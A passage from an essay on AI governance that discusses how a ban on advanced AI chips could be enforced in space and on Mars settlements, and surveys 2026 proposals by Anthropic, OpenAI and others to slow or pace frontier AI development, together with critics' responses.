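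Satellites, however, are harder to hide than a basement full of chips, because other countries can watch rockets take off. Inspectors could examine the chips before launch, but monitoring the chips afterwards would be difficult. Chips that report reliably on their own use would help, but Scher and colleagues expect developing them to take another two to five years. Until then, the safest rule would be to keep large numbers of AI chips out of space.

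A delay would be harder to police on Mars than on Earth. An inspection team that had just missed a launch window would arrive about 32 months later, while 16 H100s could finish a banned training run in 24 months. Inspectors would therefore have to live on Mars permanently. The American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at each power plant, but inspectors on Mars would also depend on the people they were inspecting to supply their air.

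A secure settlement must also be able to replace its own essential chips, which could create a supply outside the few factories that the treaty monitors. This wouldn't necessarily defeat the ban, because simple air pumps and power controls could probably run on older kinds of chip that the draft doesn't count as advanced. But a settlement that used robots for most of its work would need AI chips, and probably a way to make them.

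Once a settlement is secure, Earth can no longer enforce the rules by threatening to stop deliveries. The delay proposal would end the ban at about that point, so losing this leverage matters most if AI is still unsafe and Earth wants to continue the ban. Someone could then build superintelligence in a settlement meant to protect humanity from it.

### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. According to Channels TV, Anthropic wanted companies in several countries, especially the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify. It warned that AI training is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

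In July more than 1,000 employees of leading American AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international ways of slowing development. They wanted governments to build the means to slow down before a crisis forced them to improvise, but did not ask for an immediate pause. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026) points out that such a system would need clear rules on what triggers a slowdown, who certifies that companies are complying and when the limits end.

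OpenAI stopped much of its development work for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down whenever safety measures could not keep up. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), he thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support, though Altman added that setting a pace did not mean stopping.

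Amodei proposed putting independent reviewers inside companies, then coordinating standards among democracies, and eventually reaching global agreements. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that commercial rivals will restrain themselves as scientists did in 1975, when they agreed at the Asilomar conference to limit genetic engineering. According to Ynet, President Trump dismissed the warnings and said that whoever wins in AI wins. His adviser David Sacks said companies that wanted to slow down should simply do so. In China, the state-aligned Global Times called Amodei's plan a Cold War tactic to hold the country back.

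Sharma reports that Altman said OpenAI would adopt Amodei's proposal for independent reviewers. According to Ynet, Altman also said that before any training run meant to make a model much more capable, OpenAI now sets out why it can safely go ahead and what monitoring it needs. Voluntary commitments like these may improve safety inside the company that makes them, but they can't give China the assurance that a joint pause would require.

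In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new leading model in research to make the next generation more capable.

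Amodei wants the law to extend that wait to 60 to 90 days for every leading developer and to let a regulator prolong it. If each generation of AI takes six months to build with help from the previous one, a 90-day wait would lengthen that to about nine months, and ten generations would take seven and a half years instead of five. He also wants authorities to be able to stop the training or release of models that don't meet safety standards. Such a law could be used to impose a longer delay, although Amodei considers a complete halt hard to achieve and undesirable.

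Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Such limits would still allow superintelligence. They would require a way to measure intelligence above the human level, and researchers already struggle to predict what today's models will be able to do.

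Critics doubted that Anthropic's delay meant much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside the company can check when training was due to start or when it actually starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company had already told investors about a delay in October, and a false statement to them carries legal risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that even its best safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

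No account of these measures links them to settling space, and they are far shorter than the delay that settlement would require. Even on Musk's 2024 timetable for Mars, that delay would be about 200 times as long as Anthropic's six weeks. The companies have shown that they are willing to accept short delays while they improve security, and some of their leaders now want laws that would bind their competitors too. They have asked to approach superintelligence more slowly, but have not asked to postpone it for a generation.
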